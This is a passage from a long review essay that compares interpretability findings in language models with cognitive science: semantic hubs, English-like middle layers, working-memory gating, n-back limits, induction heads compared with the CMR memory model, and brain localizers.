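Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that language models develop a similar hub. Inputs with the same meaning should have similar activations in the middle layers, whether the inputs are English, Chinese, computer code, pictures or sounds. If one language dominated the training data, researchers should also be able to interpret this shared space using words from that language.

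To test the first part, they compared activations for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. If $h_{\text{en}}$ is the activation for an English sentence, $h_{\text{zh}}$ the activation for its translation and $h'_{\text{zh}}$ the activation for an unrelated Chinese sentence, the hypothesis predicts

$$\cos(h_{\text{en}}, h_{\text{zh}}) > \cos(h_{\text{en}}, h'_{\text{zh}}).$$

This held in all four models they tested, most clearly in the middle layers. One of the four, BLOOM, has no dominant training language.

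Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with arithmetic, images and sound. The activation for "5+3" was closer to that for "two plus six" than to those for English sums with a different value, so shared numbers can't explain the similarity. Images were closer to their own captions than to other captions, and sound clips to their own labels. They also compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formal descriptions of who did what. The match was better for the correct description than for one with the two names swapped, although both contain the same words. The models therefore encode something about roles, which the experiments on binding tags did not test. BLOOM did little better than chance on this comparison.

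The inequality is easy to satisfy, however. Suppose the first two numbers of an activation encode meaning and the third encodes language. English "dog" is $(1,0,2)$, Chinese "dog" is $(1,0,-2)$ and Chinese "car" is $(0,1,-2)$. English "dog" has a cosine similarity of −0.6 with its translation and −0.8 with Chinese "car", so the inequality holds. But its cosine similarity with English "car", $(0,1,2)$, is 0.8. A model's languages could therefore be far apart even when the inequality holds. Translations had high similarities in the real models, but Wu and colleagues caution that absolute similarities are hard to interpret.

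### Reading the middle layers in English

Wu and colleagues used the logit lens to test the second part of the hypothesis. They gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages and compared the scores of the next Chinese word and its English translation at each layer. In the early layers, neither word scored above chance. The English word scored higher from about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, and then the Chinese word overtook it.

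Chris Wendler and colleagues had already found this in Llama 2, but only in artificial tasks such as translating single words. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, English text instead went through a stage that looked Chinese. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language, and its middle layers mostly decoded into meaningless symbols.

After a comma in a Python list, the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured the English word "and", as if the list were a sentence. When the vision-language model LLaVA processed a plain red, green, blue or black image, the nearest word in its vocabulary was the colour's name for up to about 20 per cent of the image patches.

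The logit lens would give the same result for a language-neutral state if English words matched it better, so the result does not establish that these models think in English. Suppose the first number of an activation encodes the meaning "write" and the second encodes language, with positive values for English and negative ones for Chinese. Let the output vector for the English word be $(2,1)$ and the one for the Chinese word $(1,-1)$. The activation $(3,0)$ is neutral between the languages, but it gives the English word a score of 6 and the Chinese word only 3. If a later layer moves the activation to $(3,-2)$, the English word's score falls to 4 and the Chinese word's rises to 5.

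Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found that this ambiguity matters in practice. They applied several methods to the same activations in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One, a location method, compares each new activation with the usual activations for text in each language and identifies the closest language, without using the output vocabulary. This method and the tuned lens favoured the language of the task, while the raw logit lens gave much more weight to English. In two models, the decoding method and the location method rarely agreed on the main language at any stage of training.

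Neither method is definitive. The tuned lens learns to predict the final layer, so it may show the output language too early, and the location method is fitted to the language of the input. Bayazit and colleagues do not claim to know which is right. Still, the English stage is less certain than the shared meaning, because part of it depends on the choice of lens.

### Changing other inputs with English words

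Wu and colleagues also intervened on Llama 3, adding the difference between its activations for "Good" and "Bad" at layer 17 while it continued Spanish or Chinese texts. This changed the sentiment of the continuations about as well as using Spanish or Chinese words did, though those words can have little effect themselves. In Llama 2, the Spanish words meant to make Spanish texts more negative lowered the average sentiment score only from 0.144 to 0.143, while the English words lowered it to 0.097.

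The interventions on other kinds of input had clearer outcomes:

| Input | Intervention with English words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sums such as "4=1+3" | Add "two" minus "three" | Model writes "4=1+2+1" or the equivalent in up to 90 per cent of cases or slightly more |
| Python calls such as "range(end)" | Add "start" minus "end" | Model writes "range(0, end)" in up to 67 per cent |
| Image with two colours | Replace one colour's activations using the word for a third colour | Model names the new colour and the untouched one in just over 80 per cent at the best layer |
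| Animal sounds | Add a different animal's name minus the correct one | Answers to "Is this animal a mammal?" shift as predicted |

The arithmetic result is the most impressive because the model wrote "2" and then added "+1", which kept the equation true, so later computation accounted for the change. The colour experiment had a good control, since a model that only repeated the inserted word would have got the other colour wrong. The percentages are for the best layers or strengths, and the colour test had only 48 cases.

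These results show that vectors taken from English can influence how a model handles other inputs, but not that the model needs a shared space to understand those inputs. In people, semantic dementia suggests that understanding does depend on the hub.

### How much languages share

Later work supports sharing between languages but suggests it is less uniform. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) identified attention heads that contribute to translation. Removing them reduced translation quality in all eight target languages, about twice as much as removing random heads did. Removing them also made the models worse at multiple-choice questions and at judging whether sentences were acceptable, neither of which requires translation. So translation seems to rely partly on components that the models use for language in general.

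Sharing is more limited between distant languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, Japanese and Korean sentences did not fully join the shared region, even in the middle layers.

English may also matter less for grammar than for word meaning. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) measured how well interventions on sentence structure transferred between languages. The languages that transferred best in both directions tended to be the ones most similar to the others, with correlations of 0.59, 0.85 and 0.75 in three comparisons. The amount of training data mattered less overall, with correlations of 0.23, 0.72 and 0.20, though the second is still high.

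### Looking for a matching lesion

Wu and colleagues steered their proposed hub but never removed it. Disease can destroy the brain's hub while leaving other regions working, but the hub they propose is a stage of processing at which all the model's information about the text passes through the same residual stream. Deleting a whole middle layer's activations would therefore stop the model from working at all, whether or not it had a semantic hub.

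*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) made a narrower lesion. It used English prompts to find 3,000 neurons associated with each of several relations (types of fact, such as "X is the capital of Y"). Switching off a relation's neurons lowered accuracy on that relation in nearly all of the five other languages tested. This is the right kind of evidence for a semantic hub, because damage located with one kind of input impaired performance on others. But all the inputs were text, so the result is comparable to a patient losing a word in two languages. It doesn't test for the wider loss in which the patient also stops recognising the object.

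Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, made a much larger lesion. They estimated which parameters mattered for English, Chinese and French alike, and set the top 1 per cent of these to zero in six models. They then used the models' activations to predict brain activity in 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. The lesion reduced the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60 per cent. Lesions to parameters important for one language reduced it less, and mostly for native speakers of that language.

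The large lesion is a poor match for semantic dementia because it destroyed almost all of the model's language ability, whereas Warrington's patients kept much of theirs. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of roughly 150,000, the size of Qwen2.5's vocabulary, so the damaged model did far worse than uniform guessing. Cui and colleagues compared the lesion with random damage, but they acknowledge that a general collapse could explain part of the result, and suggest comparing lesions that harm language ability equally.

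A closer match would use English text alone to find what a multimodal model uses for a concept such as birds, then remove it. The model should then fail to recognise birdsong and pictures of birds, and fail to answer Chinese questions about birds. It should still be able to describe the colours in the pictures and write grammatical sentences. As the damage increases, it should confuse robins with sparrows before it confuses birds with fish. Researchers might also need to let the model keep learning between lesions. *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* found that, in a small network, damage followed by relearning reproduced the patients' decline better than damage alone.

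### Bilingual memory as a closer comparison

The hub-and-spoke model has no counterpart to the dominance of English. The hub is supposed to abstract away from every spoke, and even the graded version does not require the other spokes to use one spoke's code. If the English stage is real, it fits better with a rival proposal that *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* mentions, in which language itself gives concepts their general structure and no hub is necessary.

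Research on bilingual people is a closer comparison for the results on languages. Wu and colleagues cite three works on the hub theory but no psychological research on bilingual memory, although researchers in that field have long asked whether people reach the meaning of a foreign word directly or through their first language.

In 1984 Mary Potter and colleagues compared how long bilinguals took to name pictures in their second language and to translate first-language words into it. If second-language words were connected only to first-language words, naming a picture should take longer, because people would have to find the first-language word first. The two tasks took about the same time, which favours a direct link between second-language words and meaning.

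Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart proposed a compromise in 1994, the revised hierarchical model. In this model, second-language words start with strong links to their translations and weak links to concepts, and the links to concepts strengthen with practice. Their Dutch-English bilinguals translated more slowly into English when the words were grouped by category, such as fruit followed by furniture. Grouping did not slow their translation into Dutch, which suggests that translating in that direction depends less on meaning. Marc Brysbaert and Wouter Duyck argued in 2010 that later evidence had undermined the model, partly because even second-language words seem to activate their meanings quickly.

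Most of the bilinguals in these studies learned one language first, while a language model usually learns from all its languages together, in very unequal amounts. English made up 89 per cent of Llama 2's training data, according to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025). But the distinction between going through a word and going through a concept still applies directly to the model's English stage. The logit lens can't distinguish the two routes, because either could produce an English word in the middle layers.

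English words with two meanings could help show whether a multilingual model processes Spanish words through their English translations or goes straight to the concepts. Spanish has separate words for the flying animal ("murciélago") and the baseball bat ("bate"). If a model processes "murciélago" through the English word "bat", its activations should contain some information about baseball, and more than for "zorro", whose translation "fox" has no baseball meaning. If it goes straight to the concept of the animal, the activations for "murciélago" and "zorro" should contain the same amount of information about baseball.

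## Attention heads compared with models of human memory

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory besides semantic memory. Working memory is the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information for a current task, such as the digits in mental arithmetic. Episodic memory is memory for particular events, including which words someone read out ten minutes ago. Attention heads let a transformer use earlier parts of its text, and researchers have compared them with theories of both working and episodic memory.

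### Limits on working memory

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller noted that people can repeat back about seven items they have just heard. An item can be a "chunk" of several things, so somebody who remembers 1, 9, 4, 5 as the year 1945 uses only one item. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* cites Nelson Cowan's later estimate of about four items, which applies when people can neither group the items nor rely on long-term memory.

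Psychologists disagree about what limits working memory capacity. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, the popular models of the 1960s and 1970s explained the limit by the size of one or more short-term stores, while later models mostly explained it by a limited supply of attention. In Randall Engle's executive attention theory, the limit comes from how much attention people have for holding on to information despite interference.

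*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) proposes that the limit on working memory applies to bindings. Oberauer asked people to remember lists of words and then tested them on one word from each list. They made more errors with longer lists, but they mostly chose another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which was which.

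A limited store also needs rules for what enters and leaves it. In the gating account, an input gate controls whether new information enters working memory and at which "address", and an output gate controls which address a person reads from. For example, a cook who counts eggs while remembering the oven temperature has to update the count without changing the remembered temperature. Neuroscientists who hold this view think that clusters of neurons in the prefrontal cortex serve as the addresses, and that the basal ganglia and thalamus, deeper in the brain, open and close the gates.

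### Gating in a small transformer

Transformers have no built-in gates of this kind. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer would learn to gate if a task required it. They used a text version of the reference-back task, which researchers designed to study gating in people.

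The task has two registers, each holding one symbol. At every step the model receives an instruction, a register and a symbol, and has to output whether the symbol matches the one in that register. The new symbol then replaces the old one if the instruction is "store", and nothing changes if it is "ignore". In this example, register 0 starts with symbol 4 and register 1 with symbol 3.

| Step | Correct answer | Register 0 afterwards | Register 1 afterwards |
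|---|---|---|---|
| Store, register 0, symbol 5 | Different | 5 | 3 |
| Store, register 1, symbol 3 | Same | 5 | 3 |
| Ignore, register 1, symbol 4 | Different | 5 | 3 |
| Ignore, register 0, symbol 5 | Same | 5 | 3 |

A model could get 80 per cent of the answers right by answering "same" whenever the sequence contains an instruction to store that symbol in that register. This shortcut fails when another symbol has since replaced the symbol in the register.

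Traylor and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers, two attention heads per layer and no MLPs. After 60 passes through 100,000 sequences, it answered every question correctly in a set of new sequences. The first-layer heads combined each step's instruction, register and symbol into one vector. The second-layer heads then put 70.2 per cent of their attention on the step that last stored a symbol in the relevant register, and 0.4 per cent on steps marked "ignore".

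These percentages describe where the heads read from. To find out what controls this, Traylor and colleagues used path patching, a form of patching in which the copied activation can affect only a chosen later component. When they changed "store" to "ignore" in the relevant step and let the change reach only the keys of the second-layer heads, attention moved away from that step in every case. When they changed which register the question was about and let this reach only the queries, attention moved to the symbol in the other register, and the model compared the new symbol with that one. So the keys work like an input gate and the queries like an output gate.

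The transformer's gates function much like those in models of human memory, but its store is different. In people, a closed input gate is supposed to keep information out of working memory. In the transformer, an ignored symbol stays in the residual stream at its own position, with a key that makes it hard for later heads to find. Storing a new symbol doesn't erase the old one either. Steps marked "store" received 86.8 per cent of the attention in total, while the relevant step received 70.2 per cent. Since steps for the wrong register got only 3.3 per cent, much of the rest probably went to the current step or to symbols that the right register had held earlier.

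Networks could also do well without gating. Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more networks that differed only in their random starting values. All scored at least 94 per cent on the task, and five were perfect. Three of those five learned to pass both patching tests less than halfway through training, but many of the other networks failed the tests, some with scores as low as 49 per cent. Traylor and colleagues conclude that gating is associated with better performance, which seems right, although nobody knows how the networks that failed the tests solved the task.

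They did not test their network with more registers or unfamiliar symbols. In a similar task with one register and two symbols, Bingbin Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers did well on sequences like those in training but struggled with others. The gating result therefore shows that attention can learn to gate when a network is trained only on a gating task, but not that models trained on ordinary text do so. The closest evidence about those models comes from the work on binding tags, in which a large Llama model also matched items by a label added to their vectors.

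### Attention entropy on the n-back task

In the n-back task, people see a series of letters and say for each one whether it matches the letter $n$ steps earlier. If the letters are T, K, W, K and $n$ is 3, the second K is not a match, because the first K was only two steps back. Psychologists call such an item a lure. In earlier tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as $n$ rose from 1 to 3, as people do. This is odd, because the series had only 24 letters and the models can read texts thousands of times longer.

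Gong and Zhang (2024) used executive attention theory in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* to propose that focusing on the right letter becomes harder for a transformer as $n$ grows. To test this, they trained 50 networks for each value of $n$ on 800 series of letters, using one layer and one attention head per network.

The networks gradually learned to attend to the letter $n$ steps back, and they were more accurate at positions where they attended to it more strongly. Both accuracy and focus declined as $n$ rose. Gong and Zhang measured focus with entropy:

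$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{24}\sum_{j=1}^{i} A_{ij}\log A_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. If a position gives all its attention to one letter, it adds 0 to the total. If it spreads its attention evenly over four letters, it adds $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

They infer that dispersed attention causes the errors, but a network that has not fully learned the task would show both dispersed attention and errors, and larger values of $n$ may take more training. A more direct test would be to sharpen a trained network's attention artificially and check whether its accuracy improves. The total also includes the first $n$ letters, which have no letter $n$ steps back. If a network spreads its attention evenly at those positions, they add nothing to the total when $n$ is 1 but add $\log 1 + \log 2 + \log 3 \approx 1.79$ when $n$ is 3, even if the network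 makes no mistakes.

Nor would perfect focus be enough for these networks, which have no MLPs. Suppose the head always gave all its attention to the letter $n$ steps back. The network's score for "match" would then be a sum $u(a) + v(b)$, where $a$ is the current letter and $b$ the earlier one. It would need high scores for the pairs (K, K) and (T, T) and low scores for (K, T) and (T, K). But the two matching pairs together score

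$$u(K)+v(K)+u(T)+v(T),$$

and so do the two mismatching pairs, so no threshold can separate them. A network that succeeds has to let its attention depend on whether the letters match, as well as on their positions. The same holds for the network that Traylor and colleagues trained. They explain how it finds the stored symbol but not how it compares that symbol with the current one.

Most of the slightly larger networks that Gong and Zhang tried, with up to two layers and four heads per layer, scored above 95 per cent at every $n$. Their accuracy still fell slightly as $n$ rose, which Gong and Zhang take as evidence of a limit inherent to transformers. But this limit nearly disappears with one more layer or a few more heads, so it is unlikely to explain GPT-4's errors. Gong and Zhang themselves caution against direct comparisons with pretrained models. Such models also have MLPs, which can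 compare two letters once attention has brought them together.

### What the n-back measures

It is doubtful that the n-back measures working-memory capacity even in people. The main alternative is the complex span task, in which people alternate between memorizing items and doing another task. For example, they judge whether a sentence makes sense, then see a letter, and after several such rounds recall all the letters in order.

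If complex span and n-back tasks measured the same capacity, people who did well on one should do well on the other. *Complex span and n-back measures of working memory* (Redick and Lindsey, 2013) combined the results of 20 samples and found an average correlation of 0.20 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.24), which means the two scores share 4 per cent of their variance. When both tasks used words, letters or numbers, the correlation was 0.14. Most studies also found that practice on the n-back doesn't improve complex span performance. Redick and Lindsey concluded that researchers cannot use the two tasks interchangeably.

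The best defence of the n-back is that no single task is a pure measure of working memory. In *A task is a task is a task* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger, 2014), about 200 adults did nine working-memory tasks. Among the younger adults, the correlation between one complex span task and one n-back task was only 0.09. But when a statistical model separated what all the tasks shared from what was specific to each kind, the results were consistent with a single working-memory ability behind all nine. An earlier study by Schmiedek and other colleagues found a nearly perfect correlation between the factor shared by several complex span tasks and the factor shared by several updating tasks, including an n-back.

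Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara (2024), in *Which “working memory” are we talking about?*, point out that two of the three complex span tasks in that earlier study barely correlated with the n-back, so the near-perfect result depended heavily on the third. They gave 1,272 people several tasks of each kind. Even after they isolated what the tasks of each kind had in common, complex span and n-back shared only 20 per cent of their variance.

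Burgoyne and colleagues attribute the difference to what makes each task hard. Complex span mainly requires people to maintain information despite distraction. The n-back requires them to remember only two or three letters at a time, but they must keep dropping outdated ones. People who can't drop old letters wrongly report a match when the current letter matches one from further back.

Gong and Zhang describe the decline on the n-back as a limit on working-memory capacity. They cite Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013), *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, which reports both the weak correlations and the nearly perfect one, but they don't discuss the disagreement or cite Redick and Lindsey. If Burgoyne and colleagues are right, GPT-4's errors more closely resemble a human failure to discard old letters. The kind of error would help to decide between these explanations,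 because a model that errs mainly on lures still has the letters but not their positions. Researchers could also give many models both tasks and see whether the same models do well on each.

### Holding information and using it

People can't look back at a letter they have forgotten, but a language model's context keeps every letter available to its attention heads, up to a length that developers set in advance. A model that fails with 24 letters has therefore failed to find the right letter or to use it, rather than run out of room.

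In the 2025 paper *Unable to Forget*, Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun studied this kind of failure in large language models. They borrowed the idea of proactive interference, in which older memories disrupt the recall of newer ones. They gave the models a long series of updates to a set of values, much like repeated "store" instructions, and asked only for the latest values. Accuracy fell as outdated values accumulated, even though the right answers were close to the question. The errors came from values that later updates had replaced.

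This resembles the n-back more than complex span, because the difficulty lies in discarding old information, as one would expect with a store that never erases anything. In the tiny network of Traylor and colleagues, old symbols remained available and the heads had to select the newest. With hundreds of old values, even a little attention to each could add up to more than the attention to the right one. If the latest value has an attention score 4 points higher than every outdated value, it gets about 55 times the weight of any single outdated one, because attention weights are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. With 10 outdated values it receives 85 per cent of the attention, but with 500 it receives only about 10 per cent. This is a possible mechanism, but nobody has yet shown that it causes the errors in large models.

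Other studies also found that pretrained models failed to use information they held. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* found this in the wrong answers it examined. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported confusions between neighbouring clauses that look much like the errors Oberauer found in people. If human capacity is mainly a limit on bindings, people and models may be more alike here than their different storage capacities suggest.

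Researchers can separate the two kinds of limit more cleanly in a model than in a person, because they can block the model's attention to the outdated values and leave everything else in place. If the model then answers correctly, it had the information and the outdated values were interfering.

### Free recall and temporal context

Psychologists often study episodic memory with free recall, in which participants see a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, participants tend to recall another that was near it in the list, more often one that came after it than one that came before.

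The lag-CRP (conditional response probability) curve measures people's tendency to recall words one after another when those words were close together on the list. The lag is the number of places on the list between one recalled word and the next, and it is negative when the next word came earlier. If the list is lamp, horse, cloud, drum, plate, and somebody recalls horse, cloud, drum and then lamp, the lags are +1, +1 and −3.

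| Move | Lag | Lags still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Horse to cloud | +1 | −1, +1, +2, +3 |
| Cloud to drum | +1 | −2, +1, +2 |
| Drum to lamp | −3 | −3, +1 |

For each lag, the curve shows the number of times a person made it divided by the number of times it was possible. Here it is 2/3 for +1 and 0/2 for +2. For −3 it is 1/1, which is weak evidence because the lag was possible only once. Psychologists therefore average over many lists. In people, the curve is highest at +1 and falls gradually on both sides.

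An influential explanation is the context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), which Sean Polyn, Kenneth Norman and Michael Kahana published in 2009. It assumes that people link each word to a slowly changing mental context that contains traces of recent words. With each new word, the context becomes

$$t_i = \rho\,t_{i-1} + \beta\,t_i^{\text{IN}}.$$

Here $t_{i-1}$ is the old context and $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is what the new word contributes. A larger $\beta$ makes the context change faster, and $\rho$ keeps the context vector's length at 1.

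Take a list of four words with $\beta = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.8$. The context has one number for each word and a fifth for whatever was in mind before the list, so it starts as $t_0 = (0,0,0,0,1)$. It then becomes

$$t_1 = (0.6,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0.8),$$
$$t_2 = (0.48,\,0.6,\,0,\,0,\,0.64),$$
$$t_3 = (0.384,\,0.48,\,0.6,\,0,\,0.512).$$

CMR links each word to the context just before it, so word 2 goes with $t_1$, word 3 with $t_2$ and word 4 with $t_3$. When a person recalls word 2, two things come back to mind. One is the word's own contribution, $(0,1,0,0,0)$, and the other is the context in which the person saw it, $t_1$. The next word is likely to be one whose linked context matches these well. The table gives the dot products, and the last column combines them with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. (For simplicity it leaves out what remains of the context from before word 2 was recalled.)

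| Next word | Match with word 2's contribution | Match with $t_1$ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 (lag −1) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Word 3 (lag +1) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Word 4 (lag +2) | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The returning context $t_1$ favours neighbours on both sides equally, while the word's own contribution favours only later words because it entered the context after word 1 had passed. Together they reproduce the human pattern of a peak at +1 with smaller values around it.

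### Induction heads and the recall curve

Induction heads, which continue "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", also use one item to retrieve its neighbour. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) argue that these heads resemble the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model in both what they do and how they work.

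Transformers can do this copying in two ways. In one, an early head marks each position with the preceding token. In the other, an early head finds the previous "Durs" and passes its position to the induction head, which reads the token after it. CMR resembles the second, with context in place of position. A word brings back the context in which it appeared, and that context brings back the next word.

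The algebra supports the comparison. If $f_i$ is the vector for word $i$, CMR stores its links in a matrix $M$ by adding up the products $t_{i-1}f_i^\top$. Presenting a word $f_k$ that was on the list then retrieves

$$M f_k = \sum_{i<k}(f_i^\top f_k)\,t_{i-1}.$$

An attention head computes this if $f_k$ is the query, the earlier words are the keys and their contexts are the values, except that a real head also applies the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. CMR builds its context step by step, whereas the position information in a simple transformer is fixed in advance.

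Ji-An and colleagues gave 12 models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, a random series of 100 common words followed by the same series. For each word in the second copy, they recorded how strongly each head attended to the places around that word's first appearance. This gave every head a curve like the lag-CRP. Many induction heads had a peak at +1 and higher scores for near places than for distant ones. Ji-An and colleagues then fitted CMR to each head's curve and called the remaining error the "CMR distance". Heads with small distances were most common in the middle and late layers.

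The baseline was a set of fitted bell curves with the same number of adjustable parameters as CMR. For the 20 heads that behaved most like induction heads, the average error was 0.11 for CMR and 1.0 for the bell curves. The baseline's error is suspiciously high. The error appears to be scaled so that a flat line at a head's average attention would score about 1, so the bell curves seem to have done no better than flat lines. A narrow bell curve centred on +1 ought to fit a head with a peak at +1 quite well. The fitting procedure may have failed for the bell curves, in which case the comparison is little evidence for CMR.

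A small CMR distance doesn't establish that a head is human-like, because CMR can also fit heads that don't resemble human recall. With $\beta$ set to 1, it recalls the list in perfect order, which people rarely do. It also fitted a head that attends mostly to the earlier copy of the current word, at a lag of 0. The human curve has no value there because it only covers moves between different words. The fitted values of $\beta$ are better evidence, since those for the most CMR-like heads fell in a range similar to that for people.

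Ji-An and colleagues also removed the 10 per cent of heads with the smallest CMR distances while the models read ordinary web text. They measured how much better a model predicted the 500th word-piece of a text than the 50th, a sign of how well it uses what it has read. In most models, this advantage shrank more than it did when they removed random heads. But many of these heads are induction heads, so the larger drop might come from losing the ability to copy, regardless of how closely the heads fit CMR. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of the heads could be responsible. To test whether the fit itself matters, researchers could compare heads that copy equally well but differ in how closely they fit CMR.

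### Recall in the models' output

Attention inside a head is different from recall, which Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* by looking at which word models predict. They gave eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. They averaged the probabilities for the next word over 5,000 orderings of the list, so that associations such as the one between "blue" and "sky" would cancel out.

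Five of the eight models had a clear peak at +1 and almost nothing at −1 or +2. The base version of Mistral tended to repeat the same word, and the curves for both versions of Llama were nearly flat. None had the gradual slopes of the human curve. The models that peaked at +1 behaved more like people in a serial recall task, who have to repeat a list in its original order.

The peaks were also small. A model that guessed evenly among 500 words would give each a probability of 0.2 per cent. Base Gemma gave the word at +1 a probability of 7 per cent, the instruction-tuned Mistral gave it about 4 per cent, and the others gave it roughly half a per cent or less. One repeated word is weak evidence that the whole list is about to repeat, so a low probability may reflect sensible prediction rather than poor memory. When Bajaj and colleagues showed Llama and Qwen examples of 14-letter lists being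 repeated in order, the models followed a letter with the correct next one at least 97 per cent of the time.

The researchers then removed heads to find out which ones this ability depends on. The table shows the probability of moving to the next letter in the list. The random heads exclude the 300 that behave most like induction heads.

| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
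|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Removing 50 heads gives the clearest result, especially in the instruction-tuned Qwen, which failed completely without 50 induction heads but performed perfectly without 50 other, randomly chosen heads. This is good evidence that recalling a list in order depends on induction heads. Removing 100 random heads also severely impaired recall, and in the instruction-tuned Qwen it was even more harmful than removing 100 induction heads, so the 100-head results mostly show that a model can't do the task with that many heads missing.

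Ji-An and colleagues found human-like slopes and Bajaj and colleagues did not, but the two results are compatible because Ji-An and colleagues plotted attention scores before softmax, which exaggerates the differences between scores. If a head's scores are 8 for lag +1, 5 for +2 and 4 for −1, the slopes look fairly human. After softmax, +1 gets about 20 times as much attention as +2 and 55 times as much as −1, so the head's output comes almost entirely from the next word. The gentle slopes may be real features of the heads but have little effect on what the model does.

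### Different mechanisms with the same curve

Even if a model's curve matched the human one exactly, that would not establish that the two share a mechanism. For example, induction heads can be built in two ways. Both kinds read the token after an earlier match, but only one passes on a position, as CMR passes on a context.

Patching could test whether the model works like CMR or relies on information about the preceding word. Researchers could replace the position that the early head passes on with the position of another word. The model should then continue from the new place in the list if it works like CMR, but the change should have no effect if it relies on information about the preceding word. Ji-An and colleagues showed a theoretical similarity to CMR but did not run such a test, and they say it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers.

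A test from memory research could distinguish CMR from simple copying. In 1999 Marc Howard and Michael Kahana had people do arithmetic between the words of a list, and they still tended to recall neighbouring words together. CMR can explain this because its context changes slowly enough to link words that are some way apart. Researchers could put a few random filler words between the items of a list, repeat one item and see what a language model predicts next. A model with something like a slowly changing context should favour the neighbouring list items, while a plain induction head would copy the filler word that came right after the item the first time.

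## Brain-imaging localizers applied to language models

To study how the brain processes language, neuroscientists first have to find the regions that do it. The location of these regions varies slightly from person to person, so averaging many brains blurs them with their neighbours. A functional localizer finds them separately in each person. In a scanner, the person sees two kinds of material that differ, as far as possible, only in whether they require the ability being studied. Researchers then select the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that respond more strongly to one kind than to the other. They test what these voxels do on new data, because the data used for selection would exaggerate the difference.

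The language localizer that Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published in 2010 compares people's brain responses when they read sentences and when they read lists of non-words such as "ree umly lond", which lack grammar and meaning. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, describe the network it identifies as a set of frontal and temporal areas in the left hemisphere. The network responds selectively to language, whether people read it or hear it.

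Another localizer targets theory of mind, the ability to reason about what people believe and want. It compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. In a false-belief story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In a control story, a printed timetable still gives the old time of a bus that now leaves later. Both stories involve outdated information, but only in the first is it a person's belief. Researchers also compare hard problems with easy ones to find the multiple-demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult tasks.

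### What a double dissociation shows

A region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, so neuroscientists also study brain damage. Rosemary Varley, Michael Siegal and colleagues described people with severe aphasia, a loss of language, who could still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs.

A dissociation in one direction is weak evidence for separate systems, because one task may be harder. If language and arithmetic drew on the same resource, and language needed 80 per cent of it while arithmetic needed 40, a patient who lost half the resource would fail at language but still manage arithmetic. This account can't explain patients with the opposite pattern. In a 2018 study of 80 patients, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found that damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, while damage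 to the language network predicted difficulty in producing words. Neuropsychologists usually take such a double dissociation to show that two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain.

In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed that this inference can fail. He studied a small neural network that he and Tim Shallice had trained to read 20 concrete and 20 abstract words by way of their meanings. The network had direct connections from spelling to meaning, and "clean-up" connections that pulled a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. It used both sets for every word, but concrete words had many more semantic features and so benefited more from the clean-up connections, while abstract words relied more on the direct ones. Damage to the direct connections therefore harmed abstract words more, and severe damage to the clean-up connections harmed concrete words more.

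Each of these patterns occurs in some patients. The network had no separate systems for concrete and abstract words, though a neuropsychologist might have inferred from such patients that the brain has them. Plaut also found that lesions of the same kind and size varied in their effects, so a contrast between two patients may partly reflect which connections each lost.

### A "language network" in language models

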